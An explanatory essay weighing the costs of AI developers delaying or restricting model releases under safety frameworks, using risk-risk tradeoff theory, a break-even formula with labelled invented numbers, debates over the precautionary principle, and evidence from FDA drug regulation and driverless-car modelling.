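# The Cost of Holding AI Models Back: Risk-Risk Tradeoffs in Developers' Safety Frameworks

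## What does it mean to hold a model back, and what is a risk-risk tradeoff?

A safety framework is a policy in which a company that builds advanced AI models sets out which dangerous abilities it tests for, which protections each ability requires, and what it does if those protections are missing. The policy often calls for holding the model back, which means stopping its training, delaying its release, or limiting who may use it and for what. Holding a model back lowers the chance that it helps someone do great harm, but it also keeps the model from people who would have put it to good use, such as patients who need a new drug, scientists, firms, and the engineers who defend computer networks. A choice in which reducing one risk raises another is a risk-risk tradeoff. Scholars of regulation have studied such choices for decades in car safety, drinking water and medicine.

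AI developers face the tradeoff now. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its chief executive still expects AI to do a great deal of good. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) lists benefits in medicine, science and poverty reduction, and also writes that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are willing to hold it back when something looks wrong.

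### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

Twelve AI companies published safety frameworks after the AI Seoul Summit, an international meeting in 2024. The documents have different names, such as "responsible scaling policy" and "preparedness framework", but they share a basic logic. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) describe it as an if-then rule. If a measure of danger reaches a set level, a measure of protection must reach a matching level. They think a developer that cannot reach the required level of protection should commit to pausing development or deployment until it can. Most companies commit to less, using phrases such as "may consider" when they discuss a pause.

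Companies began writing these frameworks voluntarily, and two laws now refer to them. Developers can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires a framework. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish one and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework.

A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability that triggers the "then". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains one for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses this threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage.

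Suppose that in tests before release, a new model guides people of that kind through laboratory steps they would otherwise have failed. Anthropic's specialists consider the results alongside everything else they know about the threat and draft a risk assessment. The chief executive and a designated "Responsible Scaling Officer" then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for release. If they conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, it needs a package of protections. The part that users notice is a set of classifiers, separate AI models that check requests and answers in real time for signs of weapons work. Trusted users can get exemptions. The company also pays outsiders to look for ways around the classifiers, and it tightens security to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system.

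Once these protections are in place, the developer can release the model. If they are not ready, the developer should delay release under the if-then rule, although Anthropic no longer promises to meet its strictest standards regardless of what other developers do. Crossing a threshold therefore usually delays a model's release or disables some of its uses, rather than banning it.

### Five ways of holding back

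What is lost by holding a model back depends heavily on how the developer does it. Pausing training acts at the earliest stage, so the model is delayed or never exists, and nobody has it in the meantime. The developer's own staff lose a tool for writing code and doing research, and safety researchers lose a model to study. If each model helps to build its successor, the pause delays every later model too, so people who would never have used the paused model also lose out.

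Delaying release is milder, because the finished model exists and the developer's staff may keep using it while the public waits. Outside users bear most of the loss. The developer gives up revenue but keeps the benefit to its own research. The protection is also narrower, since a delay doesn't stop a thief from copying the weights or the model from misbehaving inside the company.

Under a restricted release, only selected outside organisations get access. How much benefit is lost depends on how well the developer chooses them. If they include the hospitals and security teams with the most to gain, much of the benefit remains. The developer is likely to leave out those it has never heard of or has no time to vet, such as small firms and independent researchers.

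A developer can also release a model to everyone and block some of its uses. Most people will notice little, but the blocks hinder those whose legitimate work resembles a forbidden use. A vaccine researcher, for example, may ask about a virus in nearly the same words as someone planning an attack. Exemptions are meant to help such people. In plans it published in 2024, Anthropic (2026) described a tiered system in which it would vet partners for trustworthiness and the benefits of their intended uses, then adjust the safeguards for those who passed. The company's threshold for novel weapons, which is higher than its threshold for known weapons, extends the protections to more uses, so more researchers will presumably encounter them.

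Finally, a developer can decide never to release a model. Everyone outside the company then goes without it, at least until another developer offers something equivalent. The company may still use the model internally, in which case only the company gains and some of the risk remains.

### Target risks and countervailing risks

The standard vocabulary for such choices comes from *Risk vs. Risk* (1995), a collection of health and environmental policy studies edited by Graham and Wiener. The target risk is the one that a precaution is meant to reduce. A countervailing risk is one that the precaution itself creates or increases. With airbags, the target risk is death in a crash, and a countervailing risk is death caused by the airbag. According to US government figures cited in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (Wiener, 1998), passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed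 32 children by early 1997.

Graham and Wiener sort these tradeoffs into four types, based on whether the new risk is of the same kind as the target risk and whether it falls on the same people. The water example below comes from a chapter of their book summarised in Esty's review *What's the Risk in Risk?* (1996). The clean-up example is Wiener's, and the other two come from Sovacool's *The low‐carbon risk society* (2024).

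| Type | New risk | Who bears it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk offset | Same kind | Same people | A ban on fungicides, meant to prevent cancer, lets fungi put other carcinogens into food |
| Risk substitution | Different kind | Same people | Less chlorine in tap water means less cancer and more waterborne disease |
| Risk transfer | Same kind | Other people | A factory cuts its toxic fumes by producing toxic waste, which goes to a landfill near someone else |
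| Risk transformation | Different kind | Other people | Cleaning up a polluted site protects the neighbours and exposes the workers to accidents |

All four types are common. Sovacool collected 75 published examples and counted 19 offsets, 25 substitutions, 14 transfers and 17 transformations, but the examples were chosen for variety, so the counts are weak evidence of how common each type is. A countervailing risk does not necessarily make a precaution a mistake. Wiener thinks three decades of American risk regulation almost certainly did more good than harm, and warns that some claimed tradeoffs are exaggerated.

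Holding back an AI model may create a risk-risk tradeoff. Anthropic says in its policy that if a single developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Graham and Wiener's term for this is an offset, because the public would face the same danger from a different source.

### When a lost benefit is also a risk

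A countervailing risk differs from a forgone benefit, which is a good that people would have had during the delay. Wiener draws a similar distinction using a hospital example. A drug can injure the patient who takes it, even if the drug is free and unlimited, and that injury is a countervailing risk. Treating the patient also uses time and money that could have gone to another patient, which is an opportunity cost. Wiener's other example is the morning shower, which uses time and hot water and also carries a risk of slipping. Falls and drownings in the bath killed roughly 300 Americans a year at the time.

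Many of the benefits people lose when a developer withholds a model are unrelated to safety. A firm earns less than it might have, or a student takes longer to learn calculus. But some benefits protect people from a danger, and losing them leaves people exposed to it. Wiener gives the example of asbestos. Banning it prevents cancers, but it was also regarded as the ideal lining for car brakes, so a ban might mean more deaths on the road.

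If a model would have brought a treatment forward by a year, patients' deaths from the untreated disease during that year count against withholding the model. This case differs from the brake linings because a ban on asbestos takes away protection that drivers already have, while withholding a model leaves patients as ill as they were before. Some people will think this difference matters morally, but it doesn't change a count of deaths, provided that each death is counted only once, as either a forgone benefit or a countervailing harm.

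### Two errors

A developer has to decide about release before it knows how dangerous the model is, so it can go wrong in two ways. It can release a model that proves harmful, or it can hold back a model that would have been safe. A capability threshold guards only against harmful release. Signs of danger set off safeguards, but no alarm rings when a harmless model has sat on the shelf for a year. A company that never released anything would have a perfect record on misuse by the public. (Anthropic does also undertake to explain, in periodic risk reports, whether a model's benefits justify its risks, but that judgement is separate from the threshold.)

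Lowering the threshold reduces harmful releases but causes more needless delays, and raising it does the reverse. To reduce both errors at once, a developer needs a better tool, such as a more accurate test or a classifier that can tell the vaccine researcher from the attacker. Graham and Wiener call such improvements "risk-superior". For airbags, the solution was to move children to the back seat and build airbags that adjust to the person in front of them, as Wiener (2020) recounts in *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*.

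### The break-even condition

Until such an improvement arrives, somebody has to weigh one side against the other. Wiener's rule for countervailing risks is neither to ignore them nor to insist on having none. The aim is to make the reduction in the target risk, minus the increase in countervailing risks, as large as possible. Adding the forgone benefits gives a simple test for a delay. Delay pays when

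p × r × H > b × T + C

The left side is the expected harm that the delay prevents (the size of a harm multiplied by its probability), and the right side is the loss that the delay causes.

- p is the chance of catastrophe if the developer releases the model now.
- r is the share of that risk that the delay removes.
- H is the harm that the catastrophe would do.
- b is the benefit forgone per month.
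- T is the length of the delay in months.
- C is the expected harm that the delay itself adds, through countervailing risks.

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose p is 0.1%, r is 50% and H is one million lives. The delay then prevents an expected loss of 0.001 × 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 500 lives. Suppose also that the model would save 100 lives a month, and that the delay lasts three months and causes an expected 100 deaths of its own. The delay then leads to an expected 100 × 3 + 100 = 400 deaths, fewer than the 500 it prevents, so it is worthwhile. If p is only 0.05%, the delay prevents an expected 250 deaths but still leads to 400, so it is no longer worthwhile. The break-even point is a p of 0.08%, so the right decision depends on being able to distinguish a 0.08% chance from a 0.1% chance.

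Waiting does not make a model safer by itself, so r depends on what the developer does during the delay. It may be large if the developer spends three months building classifiers and fixing the problems its tests found, but if the developer releases the same model with the same safeguards three months later, r is close to zero and the delay has achieved very little.

Both sides should also count only what this particular model changes. The left side should count the marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond what other available models and tools already pose. If rival models already give a would-be attacker the same help, holding this one back removes little danger. The same applies to b, because patients and scientists who can use a nearly equivalent model forgo only the difference between the two.

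The values in the formula differ across the five ways of holding a model back. Blocking a few uses keeps b small, because only the blocked uses count toward it. If a developer never releases a model, T has no end, so the cost keeps growing for as long as the model would have been useful to anyone.

The condition is deliberately crude. It measures everything in lives and treats a patient's death the same as a death in an attack, whoever the victims are. Broader risk-risk analysis does not require this. Borsuk, Felgenhauer and Wiener defend its use in the debate over reflecting sunlight to cool the planet in a 2026 article, *Risk-Risk Analysis and SRM*. They write that the method imposes no single metric and also considers each risk's timing, uncertainty and distribution across communities.

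The formula is hardest to apply to very large harms. If the example put all of humanity at risk, about eight billion people instead of a million, the harm prevented would rise from 500 expected deaths to four million, while the loss from waiting would stay at 400. Wiener holds that the case for acting in advance is strongest for risks on this scale, because nobody gets to learn from the first mistake. But he says we must also assess the catastrophic risks that precautions can themselves carry. If the delay in the example also raised the chance of human extinction by 0.05 percentage points, say by letting a more reckless developer take the lead, C alone would equal the four million lives saved, and there would be no case for waiting.

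## Does caution have hidden victims?

The break-even condition includes the people who lose out while a model is withheld. Critics of precaution have argued since the 1980s that regulators tend to forget those people because nobody can see them. When a new drug kills a patient, the family knows what to blame, but if a patient dies because a drug arrived two years late, the family usually has no idea that caution played a part.

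The critics' argument has four premises:

1. Withholding a useful technology leaves in place harms that it would have reduced.
2. Those harms matter as much as harms that the technology causes.
3. Decision-makers notice the harms that a technology causes and overlook the harms that it would have prevented.
4. A rule that looks only at the harms a technology causes is therefore biased towards delay.

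### The precautionary principle and its critics

The argument is usually aimed at the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators should act against a possible harm before anyone has proved that it will happen. The Rio Declaration, a 1992 United Nations statement, contains a weak version, under which governments should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures where damage could be serious or irreversible. The Wingspread Declaration, which a group of scientists, lawyers and activists issued in 1998, is stronger because it puts the burden of proof on those who propose an activity.

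In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued against the stronger kind of precaution, which lets people try something only after showing that it is harmless. Under that rule, he argued, people can hardly try anything, and existing dangers remain. He warned that "this very lack of change may itself be dangerous" (quoted in Thierer's *Permissionless Innovation*, 2016). He preferred what he called resilience, which means letting many people run small experiments, learning from the ones that go wrong, and recovering. *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a review of the book in *Reason*, acknowledges that some of the experimenters come to harm and that everyone else learns about the hazard while it is still small.

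Wildavsky also believed that growth itself makes people safer. He and Adam Wildavsky pointed out on Econlib, an economics website, that the death rate from accidents had halved since 1900 and that deaths from pneumonia and influenza had fallen by 88%. Such figures make it plausible that blocking progress in general leads to more deaths, but they can't be used to work out how many lives a particular delayed technology would have saved.

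*Laws of Fear*, by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2005), calls the precautionary principle logically incoherent because there are risks on every side of a decision. An earlier article, *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003), gives the example of nuclear power. An accident might be catastrophic, so a strong precautionary principle forbids building the plants. But a country without them may burn more coal, which harms health and warms the climate, so the principle also forbids going without them. Genetically modified crops might damage ecosystems, while a ban might deprive poor countries of cheaper and healthier food. A regulator who took the principle seriously could neither allow the crops nor ban them. Sunstein argues that people think the principle gives clear advice only because they look at some of the risks and ignore the others.

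This charge of bias doesn't apply to weak versions of the precautionary principle, which Sunstein calls sensible. Under the European Commission's guidelines of 2000, for instance, officials are to examine the benefits and costs of both acting and not acting. The charge applies only to rules that leave out one side of that comparison. Capability thresholds are harder to classify. They resemble a version of the principle, described by the legal scholar Richard Stewart, that allows a risky activity if it uses the best available protective technology. A developer doesn't have to prove a model harmless, but once tests reveal a dangerous ability, the required protections stay the same even if the model is also good at finding drugs.

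Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, turned these criticisms into a default rule. Under "permissionless innovation", people may try new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that serious harm will follow. Thierer allows exceptions, such as limits on who may possess uranium or bazookas. He thinks precaution makes sense when a harm is highly probable, physical, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic.

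A 0.1% chance of a million deaths would fail that list's requirement that harm be highly probable, yet it was enough to justify a three-month delay in the previous section's example. Thierer's rule and the Wingspread Declaration also share a weakness. Whoever carries the burden of proof usually loses when evidence is scarce, so each rule settles the hardest cases in advance, regardless of which mistake would be worse.

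### Why people might overlook the victims of delay

Psychologists have found several habits of mind that could hide the harm caution does. One is the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman read people lists of well-known men and women, and people thought each list contained more of whichever sex had the more famous names. People may similarly overlook illnesses that a new technology would have cured, because those look like any other illness, while an accident with the technology is memorable.

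Another is omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more severely than equal harm caused by failing to act. In a 1990 study, Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people to imagine a flu that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children, and a vaccine that would prevent it but would itself kill some children. Many people refused the vaccine even if it would kill fewer children than the flu. Loss aversion, the tendency to mind losing something more than missing an equal gain, also favors caution. Sunstein thinks it explains much of the precautionary principle's appeal, since a new danger feels like a loss while a delayed cure feels like a gain that hasn't come yet.

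The third habit concerns the difference between identified victims, whom others can name or picture, and statistical victims, who belong to an unknown group whose chance of dying has risen slightly. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1968 that the public will send money for one sick girl's operation but barely react to a tax decision that will let hospitals decline and cause a few more deaths. The victims of delay are nearly always statistical. Reason's review makes the same point about the lives that markets save, "though we can never know how or whose". The evidence that people give more to identified victims is weaker than its fame suggests. In 2023, Maier and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on charitable giving with about 1,000 people and found no extra generosity towards an identified victim.

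Even if all these habits are real, they don't always favour delay. Defenders of precaution reply that officials neglect distant dangers and that people are too optimistic about their own safety, and Sunstein grants that this is sometimes true. Scientific doubt slowed action against tobacco for years. America's *Laws of Fear*, a critical review of Sunstein's book, cites more than 60,000 deaths a year in the United States from industrial toxins, whose victims are also known only as statistics.

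Hope can distort judgement as much as fear does. In an experiment that Sunstein describes, people would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. When the threat was a painful electric shock, they would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance and $10 to avoid a 99% chance. The vividness of the shock made them almost indifferent to its probability. Sunstein says that vivid good outcomes have the same effect, which is partly why lotteries sell. People could therefore give too little weight to probability when they imagine AI helping to cure cancer, as well as when they imagine it helping someone engineer a plague.

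AI developers also differ from the regulators whom Wildavsky and Sunstein had in mind. An official who approves a harmful product gets the blame, and gains little from approving a good one. A developer loses revenue every month that it holds a model back, so it has a strong reason to notice at least part of the harm from delay. But the economist William Nordhaus estimates that the creators of a technology capture about 2% of its value, so a developer that looks only at its own accounts will undercount what the public loses by waiting. It will also undercount the harm from a catastrophe, since it could never pay for more than a small share of the damage.

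### "Any deceleration of AI will cost lives"

Thierer applied the argument to AI in *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (May 2022), citing J. Storrs Hall's claim that regulation "clobbered the learning curve" in nuclear power, nanotechnology and aviation. The idea is that engineers make a technology cheaper and safer by using it, so a delay deprives them of experience as well as time. This has some force for AI, because developers discover many of a model's faults and potential misuses only after outsiders try it. But a restricted release also provides experience, and exposes fewer people if something goes wrong.

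The best-known version of this argument is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published on 16 October 2023. Andreessen (2023) wrote: "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives." He added that letting people die by preventing the AI that would have saved them "is a form of murder". His examples of deaths that AI could prevent were car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. He named the precautionary principle as an enemy, and listed "existential risk" and "risk management" among the labels for what he called a campaign against technology.

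The next day, Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously proposing to slow AI in science and medicine. It also asked about the lives that AI might end. The first question is a good objection for specialised tools, such as software that reads X-rays, but a weaker one for general-purpose models, because the model that could help an attacker is often the same one that could help a biologist, and a delay keeps it from both. Andreessen's argument doesn't answer the second question. He may be right that every delay causes some deaths, but a delay can also prevent more deaths than it causes, and the manifesto contains no estimate of either number.

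In 2023, AI researcher Matthew Barnett made a more careful case against an indefinite pause, meaning legal restrictions with no fixed end that would delay advanced AI by more than ten years. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance of such restrictions. He accepted that a pause would give safety researchers more time, but he expected each extra year to help less than the one before, while the losses would keep growing as people went without new treatments and greater wealth. He was unsure whether a short pause would do good or harm.

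Barnett mainly worried that short pauses can turn into long ones. Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power was supposed to last three months but became part of a permanent phase-out. Biologists, by contrast, soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different organisms. Barnett thought an AI pause that required proof of safety before it could end might never end, because nobody knows how to prove a model safe.

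Suppose a developer plans a three-month delay, but there is a 10% chance that it will last ten years. The expected length is then 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 120 = 14.7 months. At 100 lives a month, as in the earlier example, the expected loss rises from 300 lives to 1,470. But a longer delay might also remove more of the danger, so r could rise along with T in the break-even condition. Barnett's case is strongest where r has stopped rising. It applies less to a company's decision to hold back one model, which the company can reverse without repealing a law.

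### Causing a death and failing to prevent one

Calling delay a form of murder assumes that letting someone die is as bad as killing them. Many moral philosophers disagree. In an example from Philippa Foot, a driver rushing to save five people may pass by one other person who needs rescuing, but may not run over someone lying in the road to reach them. One person dies either way, yet most people think the driver does wrong only in the second case. If the same holds for AI, a developer that releases a dangerous model may wrong its victims in a way that a cautious developer does not wrong the patients who wait.

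This distinction is harder to apply to AI developers than to Foot's driver. When a terrorist uses a model to make a weapon, the terrorist does the killing and the developer has unwillingly helped. A developer that delays its own model fails to help, but a government that stops a willing developer from releasing one is more like a person who blocks the rescuer's road. Andreessen's accusation is therefore more plausible against a government ban than against a company's own decision to wait.

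Few people who accept the distinction think that preventable deaths count for nothing. They can count those deaths and give extra weight to the deaths that release would cause. In the earlier example, when p was 0.05%, a delay prevented an expected 250 deaths and led to 400. If each of the 250 counts double, the total becomes 500 and the delay is worthwhile. A moral weight can reverse the answer when the two sides are close, but it matters much less when one side is a hundred times larger.

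Consent raises a related problem. A 1978 study by Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues, which Sunstein cites, found that people accept more risk for the same benefit when they choose the risk. A patient who takes an experimental drug agrees to its risks, but a developer cannot get consent from everyone whom an engineered pandemic might reach. Supporters of faster release can rightly answer that patients never agreed to wait for a cure either, but waiting leaves patients with a danger they already faced, while release may expose strangers to a new one. How much this difference matters again depends on how many people face each danger.

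### When one mistake is the last

Nassim Taleb, Rupert Read and colleagues challenged the practice of averaging gains against losses in a 2014 paper on the precautionary principle. They were concerned with ruin, a loss from which recovery is impossible. Suppose that each new AI model has a 1% chance of destroying civilisation. Any single release will probably go well, but the chance that 100 releases in a row all go well is 0.99^100, or about 37%. An airline can cover the cost of a crash with profits from other years, but no later gains could make up for the destruction of civilisation.

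A developer that applies the break-even condition to one model at a time could miss this, because each release might look worthwhile on its own. It would have to consider the whole series and include in H everything later models would have given people. Taleb and his co-authors would limit this reasoning to harms that could spread through an entire system and never be undone, for which they reserve the precautionary principle. They leave local accidents to ordinary risk management.

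Critics of precaution concede some of this. Wildavsky's case for resilience depends on society surviving the error, and according to Contemporary Thinkers, a website on political thought, he accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large harms in advance. Sunstein defends a narrower "anti-catastrophe principle". It allows regulators to plan for the worst case when that case would be catastrophic and nobody can estimate its probability, provided they also consider what the precaution costs and which dangers it creates. Thierer likewise suggests that such a principle may sometimes be needed.

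Critics of precaution have good replies to any broader use of the ruin argument. If a vivid story about the end of the world is enough to stop a technology, almost any technology can be stopped. Taleb and his co-authors applied their principle to genetically modified crops, which Sunstein uses as an example of a technology whose absence may kill people. Both sides accept that ruin is different from other harms but disagree about whether these crops could cause it. Sunstein adds that planning for the worst case directs the most money to the dangers we understand least. Sometimes it is better to spend that money on finding out how likely the danger is.

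Delay can also prolong exposure to ruin from other sources. If there is a small chance each year of a pandemic that ends civilisation, and AI would help prevent it, each year of delay adds to the total risk. The way repeated risks add up is then a reason against delay as well as for it.

A middle course is to take steps that people can undo. The psychologist Dietrich Dörner asked volunteers to run a simulated region with problems such as poverty and sick cattle. Many caused disasters by fixing one problem at a time. Some, for example, drilled wells without foreseeing how the drilling would affect the food supply. According to Sunstein, those who succeeded seemed either to grasp the whole system or to take small, reversible steps. A developer can end a restricted release if something goes wrong, but it cannot recall model weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The case for waiting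 is therefore stronger for releasing weights, even if the model is the same.

### How large is the cost?

Sunstein's discussion of arsenic in drinking water shows why it can be hard to tell whether caution kills more people than it saves. The US government proposed a stricter limit that would cost over $200 million a year. Some researchers believe that spending on regulation causes deaths because it makes people poorer, and poorer people die younger. By one disputed estimate, every $7.25 million spent causes one death, which makes about 28 deaths a year for the arsenic rule. These would be hidden victims of the kind Wildavsky described. But estimates of the lives the rule would save ranged from five a year to 112, so even if the figure of 28 deaths is right, the rule could kill more people than it saves or save four times as many as it kills.

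The range for AI is far wider. Take a five-year delay, count only the roughly eight billion people alive today, and leave out any harm that the delay itself adds. If the delay lowers the chance of human extinction by 0.001 percentage points, it saves an expected 80,000 lives, so it is a mistake if AI would have saved more than about 1,300 lives a month. If it lowers the chance by ten percentage points, it saves an expected 800 million. AI would then have to save over 13 million lives a month to make the delay a mistake, and only about five million people die each month from all causes. (Counting future generations, as Nick Bostrom has done, would favour delay far more.)

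## What did delay cost where it has been measured?

Estimates are narrower for medicine and driverless cars, because researchers in both fields have calculated how many people a delay harmed and how many it protected. Critics of delay often cite these studies, and most of the results support their case, but some of the largest numbers depend on assumptions that would be hard to defend for AI.

### The drug lag

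Before 1962, an American company that wanted to sell a new drug had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator, that the drug was safe. Congress amended the law that year to require proof that the drug worked as well. Critics soon complained of a "drug lag", in which American patients got new medicines years late or never.

The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the loss in 1973 by counting new drugs whose active chemical nobody had sold before. Companies introduced about 42 a year from 1951 to 1962, but only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), an admiring profile, reports that Peltzman found ineffective drugs to be as common as before, which suggests that the missing drugs were not mainly useless ones. It also reports that the cost of developing a drug had doubled. Peltzman put the net loss at $300 to $400 million a year in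 sickness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented.

Comparing the years before and after a law can't separate the law's effect from everything else that changed, so other economists used Britain, where the amendments didn't apply, as a control. Companies got fewer new drugs for their research money in both countries during the 1960s, but the fall was steeper in the United States. The amendments probably caused some of the drop that Peltzman measured, but not all of it. His estimate also assumes that buyers can judge for themselves whether a drug works, a premise that Reason expected the FDA to reject.

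Thalidomide is the standard example of slow review preventing harm. A German company began selling this sedative in 1957, and pregnant women took it for morning sickness. More than 10,000 children, most of them in Europe, were born with severe defects such as missing limbs. An American company applied to sell the drug in September 1960, but the FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for more evidence that it was safe, and was still asking 14 months later when doctors abroad linked the drug to the defects. Americans gave up very little because of the delay, since they could already buy other sedatives. In the break-even condition, b was close to zero and the harm prevented was very large.

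Kelsey blocked thalidomide under the old law. Thalidomide led Congress to pass the 1962 amendments, but the case is evidence for the safety review that already existed, not for the extra requirements whose cost Peltzman estimated. According to Reason, Peltzman considered the benefit of preventing such a disaster through two more years of testing and still concluded that the amendments did more harm than good.

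### What happened when reviews got faster

By the early 1990s the FDA had a backlog of drug applications and too few people to review them. In 1992 Congress let it charge drug companies fees, and in return the agency agreed to decide on applications by set deadlines. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated that the faster access to drugs saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They also estimated that drugs submitted under the new system and later withdrawn for safety reasons led to the loss of at most about 56,000 years of life, assuming that the new system was to blame for every withdrawal and that the withdrawn drugs helped nobody. The lowest estimate of the benefit is therefore about 2.5 times the highest estimate of the harm.

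Philipson and colleagues inferred the gains from drug sales rather than by counting patients who lived longer. They estimated that earlier access was worth $14 to $31 billion to patients and companies, then converted the money into years of life. A related estimate by Philipson and Sun leaves less room for error. It values faster review at $18 to $31 billion and the loss of safety at no more than $5.6 to $16.6 billion, so the lowest estimate of the gain is only slightly larger than the highest estimate of the loss.

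Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard professor, and his colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs were more likely to prove dangerous if the FDA had approved them just before a deadline. Carpenter acknowledged mistakes that the FDA pointed out in the data, but maintained that the conclusion was right. According to the corrected figures in KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, 15% of the 88 drugs that the FDA approved close to a deadline between 1993 and 2005 later had severe safety problems, compared with 5% of other drugs. At the lower rate, about four of the 88 drugs would have had such problems, rather than about 13. Reviewers may have left the hardest decisions until last, so the deadlines didn't necessarily cause all the extra problems.

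Carpenter's count includes drugs that stayed on sale with a "black box" warning, the strongest that an American label can carry. Philipson and colleagues counted only drugs that companies withdrew, so even their worst case leaves out some of the harm. But both studies could be right. Waiting in a queue makes a drug no safer, so hiring more reviewers can shorten the wait without adding risk for patients. A deadline can also save time by making reviewers decide before they finish their work, which does add risk. In the break-even condition, r is zero for time in the queue and above zero for time under review.

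### One standard for every disease

Regulators also have to decide how much evidence to demand. By convention, a drug passes its trial only if a useless drug would have had no more than a 2.5% chance of doing as well by luck. A stricter limit lets through fewer useless drugs but rejects more good ones, unless the trial gets bigger and takes longer. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, used Bayesian decision analysis to look for the limit with the least expected harm for each of 25 deadly diseases. This method starts from a probability that the drug works.

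They began by giving each drug an even chance of working. One that fails to work does nothing except cause side effects. They then measured the cost of each mistake on a scale where 0 is no loss of health and 1 is death. Approving a useless drug costs each patient 0.07, a figure they took from US data on the adverse effects of medical treatment. Rejecting a good drug costs each patient the severity of the disease, which is

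severity = (deaths + years lived with disability) / (deaths + people living with the disease)

The figures cover a single year, and a year with a mild disability counts for less than a year with a serious one. Pancreatic cancer has a severity of 0.71. Prostate cancer has a severity of only 0.05, because millions of men live with the disease and comparatively few die of it each year.

The trial has costs too. If the drug is useless, the people who take it in the trial suffer the side effects. If it works, every extra volunteer delays it for everybody else. Adding all this together gives

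expected cost = ½ × 0.07 × (a × N + n) + ½ × s × N × (m + 0.00004 × n)

- a is the chance of approving a useless drug.
- m is the chance of rejecting a good one.
- N is the number of people with the disease.
- n is the number of people who take the drug in the trial.
- s is the severity of the disease.

The number 0.00004 is an assumption about how much delay each volunteer adds. The last step is to find the trial size and pass mark that make the total as small as possible. These are some of the results from Montazerhodjat and Lo:

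| Disease | Severity | People in the US with the disease | Best limit on false approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 23,000 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 78,000 | 16.6% |
| Ischemic heart disease | 0.12 | 8.9 million | 3.3% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 23.7 million | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 3.7 million | 1.2% |

The usual 2.5% limit is far too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lax for prostate cancer. The journal version, by Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), gives limits of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. In a pancreatic cancer trial of the size that Montazerhodjat and Lo recommend, a 2.5% limit would reject about 19% of the drugs that work, instead of about 1%.

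The weakest assumption is that a drug has an even chance of working. If only one drug in ten worked, the same formula would put the best limit for pancreatic cancer at about 4% instead of 28%. A looser standard might itself lower the odds, since companies would have more reason to test unpromising drugs. The figure of 0.07 for side effects is also an average, and a drug as harmful as thalidomide would call for a much stricter limit. The general result, that the right amount of caution depends on what patients lose by waiting, is more reliable than any one number in the table. A single standard can therefore be too strict for some diseases and too lax for others.

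The FDA already has faster procedures for drugs against serious diseases, but Montazerhodjat and Lo found nothing in its published descriptions of these procedures about accepting weaker statistical evidence. Draft FDA guidance now explains how companies can use Bayesian methods to support a claim that a drug works. The change may be smaller than it sounds. *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, expresses disappointment that the first design method in the draft is to match the conventional false-approval rate.

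### Waiting for a perfect car

About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016, and human error causes more than 90% of crashes. In *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the policy institute RAND tried to estimate what people would lose if regulators kept driverless cars off the road until they were nearly flawless.

In one of their scenarios, people can buy driverless cars from 2020, when the cars are 10% safer than the average human driver. The cars improve with experience and are about 90% safer by 2035. Many buyers are wary, so it takes 40 years for driverless cars to cover 80% of all miles. In the other scenario, regulators wait until 2040, when the cars are almost perfect. Buyers then adopt them faster, and they cover 80% of miles within 30 years. By 2070, the early cars have saved 1.1 million lives and the late ones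 580,000. The 20-year wait results in 520,000 more deaths, or about 2,200 for every month of delay.

Kalra and Groves tried 500 combinations of assumptions about how quickly automated cars improve, how quickly people buy them and how much people drive. Introducing the cars early saved more lives in the long run in all 500. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) also argues that looking only at safety on the day of introduction hides important effects, such as a small early risk that leads to a larger gain later.

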